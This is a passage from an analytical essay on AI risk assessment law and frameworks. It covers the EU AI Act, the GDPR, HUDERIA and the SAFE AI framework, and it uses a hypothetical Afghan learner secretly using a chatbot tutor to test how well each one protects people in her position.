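Under Article 49, providers and public deployers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database. A public deployer's entry includes a summary of its rights assessment, which a claimants' group could read and challenge. For policing, migration and border control, however, the entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and they leave out that summary. (Article 49 already applies formally, but there is little to register until the rules on high-risk status apply.)

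Secrecy is useful here because a detailed entry might help criminals avoid detection. But it would also leave the people with most to lose from being identified with the least information about the systems that identify them. For example, a traveller in the EU could not learn from the database how many personal records a border tool searches, though travellers can learn this from Canada's public register.

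### Data protection assessments and HUDERIA

The GDPR's duty to assess depends on the risk to people, not on a list of products. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It must describe the processing, justify its need for the data, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. European regulators have published nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A popular chatbot shows at least two, since it uses new technology and processes data on a large scale.

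If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. It should seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", and it does not have to publish the result.

A regulator could also judge a saved chat against Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to limit by default how much data they process, how long they store it and who can access it. A company that saves every chat unless the user objects would have to explain why its service needs this.

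HUDERIA is a broader method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted it in 2024. It has four parts:

- In the context-based risk analysis, assessors consider what the system is for, how people build it and where they will use it.
- In the stakeholder engagement process, they identify and consult the people it may affect.
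- In the risk and impact assessment, they judge how grave each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is.
- In the mitigation plan, they decide how to prevent or reduce the harm and how people can obtain a remedy.

Nobody has to use HUDERIA, so it can improve the assessment of a willing organisation but cannot oblige an unwilling one to answer.

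### A chatbot used as a secret tutor

Suppose an Afghan learner secretly uses a general chatbot, one that its provider also offers in Europe, to study programming.

| Rules | Do they cover this use? | Who must assess it? | Would the assessor have to consider exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No | Nobody | No |
| GDPR | Yes, if the provider handles her data through an establishment in the EU | The provider | Yes for her data, but hardly for dangerous advice |
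| HUDERIA | Yes, if someone chooses to use it | Nobody | Yes, if the assessor follows the method |

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply here, because a general chatbot is not intended for any use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes the education category as AI used in institutions that may determine someone's access to education or career, such as exam scoring. The learner is not in such an institution because the government barred her from attending. She is not a deployer either, because the Act's definition excludes personal use.

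If a school in exile in Berlin used the same chatbot to mark her exams, the use could be high-risk, and the school could take on the legal duties of a provider. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But under the 2026 amendment, it can avoid that obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A small school would then have the duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

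Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the EU designated ChatGPT under this law on 31 August 2026, with four months to comply. But *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval and not its conversation. The law also concerns risks within the EU. OpenAI may therefore have to consider the risks to a teenager in Marseille whose brother reads her searches, but not the risks to a learner in Kabul who asks for a study plan.

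The GDPR fits trace harm best. An assessor has to consider risks to the learner's rights and freedoms, which include physical harm. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so it doesn't cover the brother who reads her phone, but it does cover the company that stores the chats. An assessor who thinks only of hackers would still miss the risk from the brother. Since the company can keep its assessment private, outsiders might never notice the omission.

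The GDPR is harder to apply to advice to study in an internet café, because the problem is safety rather than privacy. HUDERIA could cover it if someone consulted the learners or people who know them.

### Starting with the people affected

In these assessments, the organisation usually describes its system and then considers whom it might hurt. In *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (2020), Michael Katell and colleagues started with the people who might be hurt. With the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and community groups, they developed a toolkit that helps people recognise automated systems in government and question officials about them. In Seattle, where they worked, the city council must approve surveillance technology, so residents had a forum for their questions.

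Katell and colleagues drew three lessons. Many useful measures were not technical. Community groups got more from local materials than from ones designed to work everywhere. And describing harm as "bias" implied that better data would fix it, when people might want to ask whether the city should use the technology at all. The paper reports the researchers' experience, not a trial, so it cannot show whether better questions led to safer decisions. But the lesson about local materials suggests why a general questionnaire would miss a danger that is obvious to one neighbourhood.

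The SAFE AI Framework tries to make such involvement a routine part of humanitarian work. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, and the British government funded it. McElhinney writes in *Community-in-the-loop* that early guidance from refugees in Kakuma camp in Kenya shaped the framework's foundations.

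McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, divide the work into four stages. An aid organisation planning a secret tutor would go through them roughly as follows:

1. In problem definition, it asks whether the learners need AI at all, or whether downloaded lessons would do. It names the people in charge and makes a first impact assessment.
2. In design, it identifies risks, sets limits it will not cross, such as leaving chats on a phone, and involves learners. It then repeats the impact assessment.
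3. In development, it writes safeguards and a right to audit into its contract with the supplier, tests the tutor, and has someone sign it off.
4. In deployment, it publishes a "Transparency Card" recording its decisions, tells the community about the system, and monitors complaints and failures.

The effort an assessment takes depends on the system's risk. A tool that summarises internal notes falls in the lowest of three tiers, and assessing it takes one or two days. Assessing a system that influences who gets help, while a person still makes the decision, takes one or two weeks. The tutor would probably fall in the highest tier, because people use it directly and a mistake could do serious harm. Assessments in that tier must involve the community and continue for as long as the system runs.

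The framework fits the learner's situation better than the AI Act does. It tells organisations to consider data leaks, protection risks and how sensitive the location is, and to assume the higher tier when in doubt. But some of its steps could expose a secret school. A public card describing a tutor for girls in Kabul, or a notice to the whole community, would show the authorities what to look for. The organisation would have to limit what it publishes and give the full record to someone it trusts.

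It is too early to know whether the framework protects people. McElhinney and colleagues want to set up independent audits in a second phase, and plan to use the first organisations' cards and experience as evidence for it. For now, organisations apply the standard to themselves. The standard is not binding, and it covers the learner only if a humanitarian organisation runs the tutor.

### Consultation without power

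Organisations can also involve people just to appear to listen. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as "tokenism" when citizens have no assurance that officials will act on what they hear. Similarly, CDAC Network's *The infrastructure of trust* counts participation in AI as governance only if it can influence whether an organisation selects, adjusts, limits or withdraws a system, and calls anything less "participation washing". Amsterdam's clients' council had some influence by this test, because the city dropped several variables, but the council could not stop the pilot.

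*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals for a government agency that would receive impact assessments, require developers to consult the public, order changes and publish part of the documentation. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) argues that members of the public also need standing in court and a chance to contest both the developer's documents and the agency's judgment. Claimants who thought a city had ignored them could then challenge its assessment before anyone lost a payment.

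These proposals assume an agency and courts that people can safely approach. SAFE AI instead gives communities rights to consultation and veto. But "the community" around an Afghan learner includes the brother who would punish her and the officials who closed her school. If the community's recognised leaders held the veto, they could use it to shut down the AI tutor. A veto protects the learners only if the people who bear the risk hold it.

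Even learners may disagree, since one with a private phone may want a tutor that another considers too dangerous to have in the house. If each person can decline a tool without losing anything else, it may be better to give learners power over the default settings than to let a few of them veto the tool for everyone. People can't decline a welfare algorithm or an aid register in the same way, so there is a stronger case for a collective power to stop those systems.

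### Can a developer assess every setting?

Assessment takes time and money, and a general chatbot is used in far more contexts than a welfare office's system. If a developer distinguishes 150 countries, 20 common uses and 10 groups of users, it has 30,000 combinations to assess. At one week each, the lower end of SAFE AI's estimate for its middle tier, one team would need about 600 years.

The cost of compliance has already led to changes in the AI Act. The 2026 amendment describes the burden of complying as heavier than expected, partly because the standards are late, and it simplifies several duties for smaller companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Aid organisations have even less to spend, and McElhinney considers it unrealistic for them to create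 separate mechanisms for AI while their budgets are shrinking. If an assessment costs too much, an organisation may also drop a tool wanted by people with few alternatives, such as the Afghan learners.

The usual reply is to begin with the worst harms. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a company with too many suppliers or customers to examine them all should identify the areas where the risk is greatest. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can repair it. If a company has to choose, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable.

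Screening each of the 30,000 combinations in the example for five minutes would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year for one person working 40 hours a week. Full assessments of the worst 100 would add about two years. Ten people could do all of this in about four months, and a large AI company can afford to pay them.

This reply's weakness is that the screener has only five minutes to recognise a severe harm. Anyone can find out which governments ban girls from school or punish people for their religion, but a danger within particular families is much harder to see from a company's headquarters. Counting victims also favours large groups, so severe harm to a few hundred learners could rank below a minor problem that affects millions. The developer would need a rule that some harms, such as violence, get a full assessment however few people they threaten.

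Dividing the assessment by what each organisation controls reduces the work further. The developer can examine its own defaults, and a school or aid organisation can examine how people live where it works. When a learner uses the developer's chatbot directly, no local organisation can share the work, so the developer has to consult people who know places like the learner's.

The cost objection is also much weaker for trace harm than for boundary harm. A developer can use one test to check whether chats are saved on a phone, without knowing anything about Kabul. A safer default protects a learner there, a teenager in Marseille and a woman hiding from her husband, without anyone assessing their lives separately. Boundary harm is harder to check for because whether it is safe to recommend an internet café, for example, depends on the city, the family and sometimes the week. Developers can't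 check every such answer in advance, but they can test the most dangerous places first and correct the advice when users report harm.
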